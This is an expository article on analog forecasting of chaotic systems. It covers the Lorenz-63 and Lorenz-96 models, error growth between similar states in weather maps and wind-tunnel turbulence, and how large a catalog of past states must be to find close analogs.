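# Analog forecasting of chaotic dynamical systems

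## How a forecast is read from a catalog of past states

Analog forecasting predicts a system from its own recorded past. The forecaster searches a catalog of earlier states for an analog, a state that closely resembles the present one. The forecast is the analog's successor, the state that followed it after an interval equal to the forecast's lead time. The method requires a long enough record of the system but no equations for it. Statisticians call it nearest-neighbor prediction.

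Up to the First World War, weather forecasters relied largely on experience and on their memory of similar weather patterns, according to *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012). In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson argued for solving the physical equations of the atmosphere instead, and forecasters eventually adopted that approach. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave the older idea a mathematical form in 1969, when he used pairs of similar weather maps to estimate how fast small errors grow. *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2020) notes that large archives of observations and model output have since revived interest in analog forecasting, with uses ranging from tropical weather cycles to solar irradiance.

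### States and attractors

A state is a list of numbers that completely describes a system at one moment. For a swinging pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. The dynamics are deterministic if the present state fixes every later one. The flow map, Φᵗ, takes each state to the state a time t later.

Many physical systems lose energy through friction or similar processes. From almost any starting state, these dissipative systems settle onto a smaller set of states called the attractor. A pendulum with friction and no motor comes to rest, so its attractor is a single point. The attractor of a chaotic system is much more complicated, and the motion on it never repeats exactly.

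Analogs are harder to find when the attractor's dimension, d, is higher. The probability that the system, observed at a random moment, lies within a small distance r of a given state on the attractor is proportional to r^d. Halving r therefore halves the probability on a curve, where d is 1, and cuts it to a quarter on a flat sheet, where d is 2. For chaotic attractors, d need not be a whole number.

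How long an analog stays useful depends on the system's largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. Two states that start a tiny distance δ₀ apart are, on average, about δ₀e^(λt) apart after a time t. A positive λ usually indicates chaos, and 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. A system with n variables has n Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction in which a small difference can grow or shrink.

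### Lorenz's two model systems

Most tests of analog methods use one of two sets of equations by Lorenz. Lorenz-63, a drastically simplified model of thermal convection, has three variables:

dx/dt = σ(y − x),  dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − βz

The usual parameters of the Lorenz system are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. The variable x is the strength of the overturning motion, and y and z describe how temperature varies across the fluid. The attractor has two wings, one around each of two unstable fixed points at (8.5, 8.5, 27) and (−8.5, −8.5, 27). The trajectory circles within one wing and crosses to the other at irregular intervals.

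*Lyapunov Exponents of Two Stochastic Lorenz 63 Systems* (2017) gives the three Lyapunov exponents as 0.9056, 0 and −14.5721, values taken from earlier work. *Supervised machine learning to estimate instabilities in chaotic systems* (2022) reports 0.905 for the largest, from a separate calculation. The three add up to −13.67, so a small blob of initial states shrinks to about a millionth of its volume in one time unit, even while it stretches along one direction.

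The exponents also give an estimate of the attractor's dimension, through a rule that *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (Tan, Walker and colleagues, 2026) presents as the Kaplan–Yorke conjecture. The rule sums the exponents from the largest down for as long as the total stays at or above zero, divides that total by the magnitude of the next exponent, and adds the number of exponents summed. For Lorenz-63 this gives 2 + 0.9056/14.5721, or about 2.06, which *Curriculum learning for data-driven modeling of dynamical systems* (2021) also reports. Counting the pairs of states that lie close together gives a related measure, the correlation dimension, for which Tan and colleagues quote 2.05. The attractor's dimension is only slightly higher than a surface's, which is a large part of why analog methods do so well on it.

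Lorenz-96 is a ring of n variables, a caricature of some atmospheric quantity at points around a circle of latitude. Lorenz (2009), in *Predictability*, set it out in a paper that had circulated since a workshop at the European weather centre in the 1990s. Each variable follows

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + F

with the indices running around the ring, so that the neighbor after Xₙ is X₁. The product term moves energy between variables without creating or destroying any, the term −Xᵢ is damping, and the constant F drives the whole. The common choice is F = 8. The attraction of the model is that n is free. With F = 8, *A Systematic Exploration of Reservoir Computing for Forecasting Complex Spatiotemporal Dynamics* (2022) lists a largest exponent of 0.4 for 5 variables and 1.1 for 10. Putting its full lists of exponents through the Kaplan–Yorke rule gives dimensions of roughly 2.8 and 6.5.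 Doubling the ring therefore makes errors grow faster and, more seriously for an analog forecaster, makes close analogs much rarer. This version has a single scale; Lorenz introduced alongside it a two-scale variant, which couples each slow variable to a group of fast ones.

### The basic recipe

Suppose the catalog holds states recorded at regular intervals, and the present state is x(0). The simplest forecast for a lead time t takes four steps.

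1. Choose a distance between states. The straight-line distance is a common choice. A variable with wide swings will dominate it, so a forecaster often rescales the variables first.
2. Find the past state a(0) with the smallest distance to x(0).
3. Pass over any candidate from the recent past and take the next nearest instead. The usual name for the excluded period is the Theiler window.
4. Read off the successor a(t) and use it as the forecast of x(t).

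Step 3 guards against a trivial match. The state a moment ago is always close to the present one because the system has hardly moved, and both belong to the same pass through that region of the attractor. Its successor may also not have been recorded yet.

Suppose the current Lorenz-63 state is (4.111, 6.978, 13.847) and the catalog contains (4.120, 6.970, 13.850) from a much earlier pass. The distance between them is about 0.012. The forecast for one time unit ahead is the state the catalog records one time unit after that earlier state.

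A forecast can use several analogs. *Structural and Lagrangian properties of analogue ensembles to characterize multifractality* (2026) describes the two standard ways of choosing them, which are to accept every past state within a fixed distance or to accept the K nearest. Using a fixed distance controls the quality of the matches but may leave none in a region the system rarely visits. Taking the K nearest always produces a forecast, though some of the analogs may be poor. Tan and colleagues recommend averaging over several successors because this is more robust to noise, and suggest giving nearer analogs more weight.

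The forecaster can either jump straight to the successor at lead time t or move one step at a time, searching the catalog again after every step. With a single analog and the full state, both methods give the same forecast, because the copied successor is in the catalog and is its own nearest neighbor. They differ when the forecaster averages several successors, because the average is generally a state that the catalog does not contain.

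### Why analogs exist and why their successors help

The method depends on the system returning close to states it has visited before. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that if a system's motion is bounded and preserves volume in the space of states, almost every trajectory that leaves a region returns to it infinitely often. Dissipative systems do not preserve volume, but Cecconi and colleagues point out that the theorem still applies to them if the trajectory starts on the attractor and the system is ergodic, meaning that one long trajectory visits every part of the attractor in the right proportions. The theorem does not guarantee that a system will return to the transient states it passes through on its way to the attractor.

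The theorem does not give the length of time before a return. Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, measured this wait in Lorenz-63 from 40 reference points, sampling every 0.02 time units and matching short histories of x instead of full states. At the loosest of three tolerances, the wait was 222 steps. Halving the tolerance raised it to 607 steps, and halving it again raised it to 1,636. Each halving multiplied the wait by about 2.7, whereas a dimension of 2.05 would imply a factor of about 4.1 in the limit of very small distances. Popovich found that return times on finite records generally fall short of the theoretical slope, so these figures probably understate the wait at finer tolerances. The required catalog size depends on how the wait grows with d.

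Recurrence supplies analogs, and the smoothness of the flow map makes their successors similar. *Relationship between unpredictability and intermittency in shell models of turbulence and experiments* (2025) bases the assumption of similar successors on Poincaré's theorem, but the theorem alone would allow a system to return close to an old state and then do something entirely different. Cecconi and colleagues quote the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who thought it useless to know that the same causes have the same effects, since the same causes never recur. He thought the useful axiom was "that from like antecedents follow like consequents."

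For a smooth flow map this becomes a formula. If the analog obeys the same dynamics as the present state and lies close enough to it, then

a(t) − x(t) ≈ J · (a(0) − x(0))

where J is the Jacobian of the flow map, the matrix of its partial derivatives at x(0). The forecast error is the initial mismatch, stretched in some directions and squeezed in others. Platzer and colleagues list what has to hold: a continuous flow map, a catalog dense enough to offer near neighbors, and analogs whose dynamics match those of the system. A weather record from a different climate would fail the last condition however long it was.

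A version of the formula was tested on Lorenz-63, with an extra term to account for a deliberate change of σ from 10 to 9 in the analogs' equations. The approximation held throughout the forecast for the 10th analog. After about 0.7 time units, the 100th analog was too far from the true trajectory, and the formula described its error poorly from then on.

### How far ahead an analog can predict

An analog amounts to a slightly wrong measurement of the present state, followed by a perfect integration of the system's own equations. Its error therefore grows as any small error does. Write δ₀ for the initial distance between analog and present state, and Δ for the largest error that the user will tolerate. The forecast is acceptable until

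δ₀e^(λT) ≈ Δ

Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives λT ≈ ln(Δ/δ₀), and so the predictability time is

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

In the Lorenz-63 example, δ₀ is 0.012. With a tolerance of 1, which is small against an attractor tens of units across, the ratio of tolerance to δ₀ is about 80, and its natural logarithm is 4.4. Dividing by the leading Lyapunov exponent, 0.9056, gives a forecast horizon of 4.8 time units. Each tenfold reduction in δ₀ would add ln(10)/0.9056, or about 2.5, time units, but at a dimension of 2.05 the wait for an analog that close would be 10^2.05, or about 112, times longer.

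The same formula applies to a forecast from equations, with the error in the measured starting state replacing the analog's distance. In a non-chaotic system, errors usually grow as a power of time rather than exponentially, so a good analog stays accurate much longer.

The formula is only a guide. It holds strictly when both δ₀ and Δ are very small, because exponential growth slows and stops as the error approaches the size of the attractor. The exponent is also an average over the whole attractor, and an error may grow much faster than average from some states or shrink for a while from others. Platzer and colleagues state that analog forecasts of chaotic systems can work only at lead times below the Lyapunov time, 1.1 time units here. This bound is sensible for their small-error analysis but too strict as a general limit, since the logarithm lets T reach several times the Lyapunov time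 whenever the analog is much closer than the tolerance.

### Delay coordinates

Often the forecaster can measure only one variable, not the full state. A single value is rarely enough to find a true analog. A pendulum, for example, passes through the same angle swinging left and swinging right, but an earlier reading of the angle shows which way it is moving. Delay coordinates apply this idea. The forecaster replaces the unknown state with the list x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ) and so on, which has m values of one variable at a fixed spacing τ, and searches for past lists that resemble the present one. Floris Takens proved that, for almost any smooth system with a D-dimensional space of states and almost any smooth measurement, 2D + 1 values are enough to reconstruct the motion, with distinct states giving distinct lists. Later work showed that m need only exceed twice the dimension of the attractor.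 For Lorenz-63, the first condition gives seven values of x and the second gives five. In principle any spacing works, but with noisy data a very short τ gives nearly identical values, and a very long τ gives values that chaos has made almost unrelated.

Rupe, Vesselinov and Crutchfield (2022), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems*, used analogs to forecast x in the Lorenz-63 system. Analogs of the full state tracked the true trajectory for almost four Lyapunov times. Analogs that matched only the present x lost it immediately, though the forecast still looked like plausible Lorenz motion. With seven delayed values of x, the forecast again lasted about four Lyapunov times. In a forecast of one variable of a 50-variable Lorenz-96 system with F = 4.6, the mean squared error over 1,000 steps fell from 3.35 with 3 past values to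 0.15 with 120. Each result comes from a single illustrative forecast, not an average over many starting points, and Rupe and colleagues warn against expecting such gains in general.

### Measures of skill

The most common score is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome over many forecasts. It has the same units as the variable and gives heavy weight to large misses. It typically rises with lead time, then levels off once the forecast is unrelated to the outcome.

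A forecast from K analogs also supplies an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes whose spread should indicate how far to trust the forecast. Comparing the spread with the error of the ensemble's mean over many forecasts tests whether it does. If the true outcome behaves like one more member of the ensemble, the average squared error equals the average variance of the members times (1 + 1/K), so with ten members the typical error should exceed the spread by about 5 percent. If the spread is much smaller than this relation implies, the forecasts are overconfident; if it is much larger, they are vaguer than they need to be. Passing this test does not show that the forecasts are accurate, because K states picked at random from the catalog would also pass, despite having no predictive skill.

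A forecast's accuracy should be compared with that of two standard baselines that take no skill to make. Persistence predicts that the present value will continue, and climatology, as meteorologists call it, predicts the variable's long-run average. If s is the variable's standard deviation, climatology has a root-mean-square error of s at every lead time. Persistence starts with no error, but its error grows to about 1.4s because the root-mean-square difference between two unrelated values is √2 times the standard deviation. The error of a single analog also ends near 1.4s, worse than climatology, while the error of the mean of many analogs levels off close to s. An ensemble mean can therefore look better than a single analog at long lead times merely because averaging pulls it toward the long-run average.

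At very short leads, persistence is the harder baseline to beat. The initial error of a copied successor equals the distance between the analog and the present state, so it becomes more accurate than persistence only after the system has moved about that far. In Lorenz-63 with a good catalog, this takes a tiny fraction of a time unit. In a slowly changing system with a short record and poor analogs, persistence can remain more accurate for much of the useful forecast range.

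## Error growth between similar states: weather maps in 1969 and turbulence in 2026

### Matching weather maps by hand

Before computers, forecasters plotted reports of pressure, wind and temperature on a chart and compared the chart with earlier ones, according to the magazine American Scientist. By 1920 the British Meteorological Office had an Index of Weather Maps, which grouped old charts by type so that a forecaster could quickly find those that resembled the current map.

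Richardson, who had joined the Meteorological Office in 1913, attacked this practice in the preface to *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). He pointed out that astronomers use the laws of motion to calculate the positions of the sun, moon and planets for the Nautical Almanac, which is accurate far in advance. They don't search for a past date with the same arrangement, which probably never occurs twice. Richardson saw no reason to expect a catalog of old weather maps to contain today's, and he wanted to calculate the weather as astronomers calculate those positions.

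Richardson's argument against exact repeats is hard to answer, but an analog forecast needs only a close match. He had no measurements of how close the matches were or how quickly similar maps diverged. His alternative, computing the weather, was also far from practical in 1922. He called doing so faster than the weather happens a dream for the dim future, and his own trial forecast was badly wrong.

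### Why Lorenz wanted analogs

By the 1960s computers had made Richardson's method work, and Lorenz supported it. Cecconi and colleagues quote his view that forecasting the atmosphere from analogs would probably fail, because its recorded history was unlikely to contain any truly good ones. He wanted to use analogs instead to measure how predictable the atmosphere is.

Researchers usually measured error growth by running a model of the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting states and timing how fast the difference grew. In models from the mid-1960s, small errors doubled in about five days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to that doubling time.

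A doubling time from a model may reflect the model more than the atmosphere. Dockery (1972), in *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan*, a master's thesis that Lorenz supervised, explains that the models computed only the larger motions and had to approximate the effects of everything smaller. Nobody could therefore be sure that they correctly handled the influence of small errors on large weather systems. Two similar maps from the weather record avoid this problem. Either map can be treated as the other plus a small error, and the maps of the following days show how that error grew in the real atmosphere, with motions of every size included.

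### Five years of weather maps

Lorenz published the study in 1969 as *Atmospheric Predictability as Revealed by Naturally Occurring Analogues*. His catalog contained two maps a day from 1963 to 1967, about 3,650 in all. Each map gave the heights at which the air pressure equals 200, 500 and 850 millibars at about 1,000 grid points over the Northern Hemisphere, so a state was a list of roughly 3,000 numbers. Lorenz chose heights for convenience. Wind and temperature would have served equally well, because they are closely tied to the heights on the scale of his grid.

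He measured the difference between two maps by the root-mean-square difference in height across the grid, averaged over the three levels. He compared only maps from different years, a condition that served the same purpose as a Theiler window. The maps also had to fall within a month of each other in the calendar, so that winter maps were not matched with summer ones. These conditions left more than 400,000 pairs.

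None of the pairs was close, and even the best differed by more than half as much as an average pair. Lorenz described the catalog as having "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". From the distribution of the differences, he estimated that it would take 140 years of maps to find a pair half as far apart as the average, which would still be a poor match. The meteorologist Huug van den Dool later estimated that it would take around 10³⁰ years to find a hemispheric match within observational error.

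The differences between the most similar maps grew by nearly 10 percent a day, a doubling time of about eight days. Lorenz did not take this as the doubling time of a small error, because these errors were already close enough to the typical difference between unrelated maps for their growth to have slowed. To correct for the slowing he assumed a quadratic law, which in its usual form is

dE/dt = aE − bE²

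where E is the size of the error. Dividing by E gives the relative growth rate, a − bE. It falls along a straight line from a, for a tiny error, to zero at E = a/b, where the error has saturated. Lorenz had measurements only from the part of the line where errors are large, and he extended it back to E = 0. The result was a doubling time of about 2.5 days for truly small errors, half the figure from the models. At that rate, halving the error in the observations would add 2.5 days to the useful range of a forecast instead of five.

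Lorenz measured the eight-day doubling time, but the 2.5-day figure for tiny errors is a long extrapolation that depends on an assumption about how growth slows. Under the quadratic law, if tiny errors double in 2.5 days, an error growing at the eight-day rate must already be at about 69 percent of its saturated size. If the relative growth rate fell with the square of the error instead, the same observations would imply a doubling time of about 4.2 days for tiny errors. Lorenz's data had no pairs close enough to distinguish between the two laws.

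Dockery repeated the exercise in a laboratory, using a rotating pan of water heated at the rim and cooled at the center, which forms a wavy jet resembling the jet stream. Dockery measured the surface flow in about 100 photographs and compared them in pairs. The smallest measured errors doubled in 6.6 of the tank's "days". Extrapolating with the quadratic law gave 1.7 days for smaller errors, which was not statistically different from Lorenz's 2.5. This agreement is weak support because it is based on only about 100 photographs and relies on the same extrapolation and the same kind of mediocre analogs. Because the pan has no mountains or coastlines, Dockery also tried rotating the photographs against each other to create more pairs, but found no additional good matches.

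Forecasters usually restrict what they try to match. According to the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology, atmospheric analogs as close as current observational error are unlikely unless the search is limited to a single variable within a radius of about 1,000 kilometers, or to three or fewer degrees of freedom. Present-day analog forecasts of surface wind are limited in a similar way. Researchers also still study whole weather patterns. *System Predictability Assessed by Low Wavenumber Fourier Components* (2023) follows analog pairs, as Lorenz did, to estimate how long persistent patterns such as atmospheric blocks remain predictable.

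### A wind-tunnel record

In *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) returned to Lorenz's question with a record that does contain close matches. The data came from a large wind tunnel at Modane in the French Alps, where air flowed through a grid at an average of 20.5 meters per second. A thin heated wire behind the grid measured one component of the velocity at one point 25,000 times a second for 1,000 seconds, giving 25 million readings. The largest eddies took about 94 milliseconds to pass the wire, and the smallest, which viscosity smooths out, took about 0.2 milliseconds.

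Each state was a delay-coordinate list of three successive velocities, spaced 40 microseconds apart. The group searched the first 419 seconds of the record, or about 10.5 million readings, for the 50 nearest neighbors of each test state. The roughly 2.1 million test states came from an 84-second stretch that began 419 seconds after the searched part ended, so that no correlation could survive between the two.

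The group then measured error among the analogs themselves. The initial error, δ₀, is the average squared distance between all pairs of the 50 analogs, and δ(τ) is the same average for their successors after a time τ. They left out the test state because it is just one more sample of the same kind of flow.

When velocities are scaled by their typical fluctuation, δ levels off at 6 once the successors are unrelated, because each of the three values contributes twice its variance of 1. The best analogs had a δ₀ below 0.00001. Since δ is a squared distance, they were at most about 0.13 percent as far apart as unrelated states. Even the worst group, with δ₀ between 0.01 and 0.1, was no more than 13 percent as far apart. Lorenz's best pair exceeded 50 percent, because his states had to match in 3,000 numbers instead of three.

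### Three stages of growth

Meteorologists already knew in 1969 that no single doubling time could describe how errors grow in the atmosphere. Errors in the position of a thunderstorm double in minutes, while errors in a large cyclone take days to double. Turbulence theory divides error growth into three stages to account for this range of scales, and Granero Belinchon and colleagues looked for each stage in the wind-tunnel data.

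At first the error is exponential:

δ(τ) ≈ δ₀e^(γτ)

This is the ordinary growth of a small error in a chaotic system. Because δ is a squared distance, γ is twice the growth rate of the distance itself. This stage lasts as long as the difference between the two states is smaller than the velocity differences across the smallest eddies, where viscosity keeps the flow smooth.

The next stage is algebraic, meaning that the error grows as a power of time. Its origin is the roughness of a turbulent velocity field. In a smooth flow, the velocity difference between two nearby points is proportional to the distance r between them. In turbulence, over a wide range of distances, it is proportional to about r^(1/3), which falls off much more slowly as r shrinks. Two particles drifting apart at that speed obey dr/dt = c·r^(1/3), with c a constant. The solution is

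r^(2/3) = r₀^(2/3) + (2/3)ct

As the initial separation r₀ goes to zero, the separation r at a later time t approaches ((2/3)ct)^(3/2), which is greater than zero. Physicists call this spontaneous stochasticity. In the idealized rough flow, even a perfect measurement of the starting point would not determine the outcome. A real fluid is smooth at the smallest scales, which delays the effect because a tiny error must grow exponentially before it reaches the rough range.

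The same argument predicts that the velocity error δ grows in proportion to time in a flow with no average motion. In the wind tunnel, the air streams past a fixed wire, so a delay τ mostly corresponds to a distance along the flow equal to the average speed times τ. The squared velocity difference across a distance r is proportional to r^(2/3), so δ should grow as τ^(2/3).

Finally the error saturates. The successors have become as different as states picked at random, and δ stays at 6.

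The wind-tunnel curves rose exponentially, then algebraically, and eventually leveled off at the expected value. The exponential stage and the start of the algebraic stage both fell within the first 1.2 milliseconds. Longer lists of 10 or 15 velocities gave the same sequence with a slightly longer exponential stage.

### Why the growth rate depends on the quality of the analogs

In the simplest theory, γ is a property of the flow, and neither it nor the exponent of the algebraic stage should depend on the initial error. In the measurements, both fell steadily as the analogs got worse. The algebraic exponent fell from about 0.79 for the best analogs to 0.42 for the worst, matching the expected 2/3 at a δ₀ of about 0.0001.

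Lorenz had expected poor analogs to diverge more slowly than good ones because larger errors are nearer to saturation, where nonlinear effects slow their growth. Granero Belinchon and colleagues propose instead that the difference comes from how the search selects states. A state's 50 nearest neighbors are closer when the flow visits that kind of state more often. Turbulence is intermittent, with long stretches of moderate fluctuation between short, violent bursts. A moderate state has many close neighbors in the record and gets a small δ₀, while a burst has few and gets a large one. Grouping the results by δ₀ therefore also groups them by type of event, so the curve for poor analogs mostly describes bursts.

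On this reading, errors grow at a lower relative rate during bursts. The lower algebraic exponent makes sense, because bursts are the roughest parts of the signal and a rougher signal has a smaller exponent. The lower γ is more surprising, and the group says it needs further investigation, preferably with numerical simulations. Crisanti and colleagues had argued in 1993 that an intermittent flow has a distribution of Lyapunov exponents, and the low values for poor analogs could belong to its lower end.

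Both explanations could be true, and the measurements do not distinguish between them. Errors in the small eddies saturate long before errors in the whole signal do, so an error that is tiny compared with the total fluctuation may already be too large to grow purely exponentially. Comparing error growth for close and distant analogs of the same test state could separate the two causes, because it would hold the type of event fixed.

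In his 1969 paper, Lorenz considered whether this kind of selection effect might have made his growth rates spurious, with the smallest errors falling on states where errors grow fastest. He rejected the possibility. In the wind-tunnel data, the smallest errors do fall on states with faster growth, so a growth rate averaged over the best analogs in a catalog may describe common states better than rare ones. Lorenz could still be right about his maps, which cover much larger scales and a far narrower range of errors.

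Bursts are no easier to forecast despite their slower error growth. *Relationship between unpredictability and intermittency in shell models of turbulence and experiments* used 70 analogs to forecast the same wind-tunnel signal one reading ahead, fitting a weighted linear regression from analogs to successors. The largest errors occurred at the largest jumps in velocity. Forecast error depends on both the initial mismatch between a state and its analogs and how fast that mismatch grows, and bursts start with a large mismatch because their analogs are poor.

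The same paper forecast a shell model, a set of equations in which each variable represents eddies of one size. For a large-scale variable, the forecast error was several orders of magnitude smaller than the change from one step to the next. For a variable near the smallest scale, the error was as large as the change, so the analogs were of little use there even for a single step.

### States that match at the probe but not in the flow

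The wind-tunnel study treats two moments as similar states of the flow if their lists of three velocity readings are similar. The three readings span 80 microseconds, during which about 1.6 millimeters of air passes the wire. Together they amount to the velocity at one point and its first and second time derivatives. By the end of the first 1.2 milliseconds, the wire is measuring air that was about 2.5 centimeters upstream at the start. The search did not require that air to be similar in the two cases. Later readings can therefore differ because chaos has amplified a small mismatch or because different eddies have reached the wire.

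Three delayed values are sure to be enough to identify the system's state only if the attractor's dimension is below 1.5, and fully developed turbulence has a far higher dimension. Using 15 values lengthens the match to 0.56 milliseconds, still under 1 percent of the time a large eddy takes to pass.

The best test of the inference comes from an earlier paper by a member of the same group, *Analog-based ensembles to characterize turbulent dynamics from observed data* (Granero-Belinchón, 2026; first appeared in 2025). Granero-Belinchón applied nearly the same method to the Modane record and to two artificial signals. Both artificial signals were filtered random noise with the same correlations over time as the wind-tunnel velocity, and one also had intermittent bursts. Neither came from a deterministic system, so neither had equations of motion that could amplify a small difference between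 states.

The average spread of the successors grew in the same way in all three signals. It was proportional to τ² up to the time scale of the smallest eddies, then to τ^(2/3) up to the time scale of the largest, and then stayed constant. A successor equals the analog's present value plus the change over the following time τ. If all the analogs have nearly the same present value, the variance of their successors is nearly the variance of those changes, which depends only on the signal's correlations. Any signal with the same correlations will therefore produce the same average curve, whether it is chaotic or random.

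This weakens part of the October study's interpretation. Turbulence theory predicts an algebraic stage with an exponent near 2/3, but noise with the right correlations also has one, so the stage alone is not evidence that errors in the full flow have lost their dependence on the initial state. The exponential stage is a better candidate for a sign of chaos, but it is very short. Only five readings fall within the passage time of the smallest eddies, and with so few points an exponential is hard to distinguish from a power such as τ². Fitting the same exponential to the artificial signals would show whether it requires chaotic dynamics, but Granero Belinchon and colleagues report no such fit.

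The comparison favors the explanation based on selection. In the noise without bursts, the spread of the successors did not depend on the initial spread of the analogs, except at the shortest times. In the noise with bursts and in the wind-tunnel record, the successors' spread rose as a power of the initial spread, and this dependence faded as τ approached the scale of the largest eddies. Since the two artificial signals were built to have the same correlations, the bursts must account for the difference between them, and they probably cause the dependence in the real flow too.

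When Granero-Belinchón replaced the analogs with randomly chosen states, the spread no longer grew with time. Three recent velocities therefore do narrow the range of likely velocities over the next few milliseconds. The growth curve measures how predictable the velocity at the wire is from those three values alone. Measurements of the air upstream could improve the forecast, so the curve does not set a limit on the predictability of the flow itself.

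Lorenz's maps have a milder form of the same problem. He noted that two atmospheric states should ideally also agree in water vapor, clouds, sea-surface temperature and snow cover, but he compared only the heights of three pressure surfaces. Some of the divergence he measured may have come from initial differences that the maps did not show.

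## How large a catalog must be: the Lorenz-96 model with 20 and 21 variables

Cecconi and colleagues ran the Lorenz-96 ring with the forcing F set to 5, once with 20 variables and once with 21. Both rings are chaotic, but close analogs are far more common in the larger one. They deliberately chose a case that goes against the usual expectation that a state with more variables is harder to match because more numbers have to agree.

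For each ring they picked 1,000 reference states, far enough apart in time to count as independent, and compared them with catalogs of 1,000 to 10 million states. They counted the pairs within a distance ε of each other, where ε is a fraction of the attractor's size, so ε = 0.01 means a match to within 1 percent. Because they had the equations, they could search the states that came after each reference state instead of those before it, which makes no difference to the statistics.

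For small ε, the fraction of pairs of states within a distance ε of each other was proportional to ε^d, with d about 3.1 for 21 variables and 6.6 for 20. A match ten times closer is therefore about 1,300 times rarer with 21 variables and about 4 million times rarer with 20. The 21-variable ring had analogs as close as a ten-thousandth of the attractor's size, while the 20-variable ring had almost none closer than a hundredth, even among 10 million states.

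The exponent d is the attractor's dimension, and the number of variables only sets an upper limit on it. The dimension usually rises with the number of variables, as it does from the 5-variable to the 10-variable ring at F = 8. The reversal at F = 5 is specific to that forcing and those ring sizes, and *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* (2018) calls it "a peculiar detail of the considered model". It is useful because it separates the attractor's dimension from the number of variables, which are easy to confuse.

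### Catalog sizes for a 1 percent match

According to Cecconi and colleagues, 100 states are enough to find a 1 percent match in the 21-variable ring, but 10 million are too few in the 20-variable ring. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017), which uses the same data, says the 20-variable ring requires at least a billion.

Counting pairs gives a rough check on these figures. Comparing 1,000 reference states with 10 million catalog states gives 10 billion pairs. In the 20-variable ring, matches begin to appear at about 1 percent, so roughly one pair in 10 billion is that close. A forecaster with a single present state would need about 10 billion catalog states to expect one such match, which is consistent with the estimate of a billion or more.

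In the 21-variable ring, at least one pair of states in 10 billion lies within a ten-thousandth of the attractor's size. Raising the distance a hundredfold, to 1 percent, multiplies that fraction by 100^3.1, or about 1.6 million, so at least one pair in 6,300 should match. The quoted catalog of 100 states is compatible with this bound but is smaller than any catalog used in the pair counts, the smallest of which held 1,000 states. A few thousand is a safer estimate. With either figure, the catalog sizes needed for the two rings differ by a factor of at least 100,000.

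### Kac's lemma

Suppose a system spends a fraction p of its time in some region of its attractor. In a long record of M states, about pM lie in the region, so the average gap between one and the next is M/(pM), or 1/p. Mark Kac proved the exact result, known as Kac's lemma, that an ergodic system's mean return time to a region, measured in sampling steps, is one over the region's probability. *Recurrence time analysis, long-term correlations, and extreme events* gives an example in which a range of values with probability 0.01 has a mean return time of 100 steps.

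An analog within ε is a visit to a small ball around the present state, and the probability of that ball is proportional to ε^d. The catalog must be about as long as the mean return time, so

N ~ (1/ε)^d

For a match to within 10 percent, this gives about 115 states when d is 2.06, and 4 million when d is 6.6. For a match to within 5 percent when d is 10, it gives about 10¹³ states. At one state a day, such a catalog would cover 28 billion years, about twice the age of the universe.

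The formula is much better at comparing catalog sizes than at estimating their absolute values. For a 1 percent match in the 20-variable ring, it gives 1.6 × 10¹³ states, over a thousand times more than the pair counts imply. The discrepancy is a constant factor that the power law omits, which depends on how the system distributes its time over the attractor and on how the attractor's size is defined. If most states lie in a region much narrower than the largest distance between any two states, matches are more common than the formula suggests.

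### Why the limit does not depend on chaos

This argument does not involve the growth of errors. Cecconi and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of n harmonic oscillators whose frequencies are not in whole-number ratios. The motion is regular, and its largest Lyapunov exponent is zero. The amplitudes never change, so n phases determine a state, and the wait for a match grows as (1/ε)^n.

With ten such oscillators, each phase has a 1/10 chance of matching to within 5 percent of a cycle in either direction, so all ten match together once in 10 billion tries. An analog that close would remain good forever, because its phases advance at the same rates as those of the present state. In Lorenz-63, by contrast, errors grow quickly, but analogs are plentiful because the dimension is only 2.06.

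Cecconi and colleagues conclude that chaos is the main limit for a forecaster who knows the equations, while a forecaster who has only a record of past states is limited by how long the system takes to return close to one of them. This is right if the analog only has to be within a fixed distance of the current state. Chaos also matters if the forecast has to stay accurate for a fixed time, because the faster errors grow, the closer the analog must be at the start.

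Tides show how much a low dimension can help. Laplace worked out the governing equations, but the shapes of coasts and seabeds made them impractical to solve for a particular harbor. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead described the water level as a sum of 10 or 20 regular oscillations. They took the frequencies from astronomy and fitted the sizes to past records from the same place. Later analyses of tidal records found effective dimensions of only 3 to 4, even though the water also contains small-scale turbulence of vastly higher dimension. The turbulence has little effect on the water level. Similarly, in two-scale models, the slow variables can have good analogs even if the full state does not. But tidal prediction is only indirect evidence for analog forecasting, because Kelvin and Darwin fitted oscillations and did not search for similar past states.

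### From an average wait to a 95 percent chance

A catalog as long as the mean return time does not guarantee a match. If each of N independent states has probability p of being close enough, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − p)^N. At N = 1/p this is about e⁻¹, so the forecaster finds an analog only 63 percent of the time. In 1994 Huug van den Dool asked for a 95 percent chance instead. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, restate that condition as

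N > ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α^d) ≈ 3/α^d

where α is the chance that two randomly chosen states agree closely enough in one degree of freedom. The 3 is −ln(0.05), so greater certainty triples the catalog but does not change how it grows with d.

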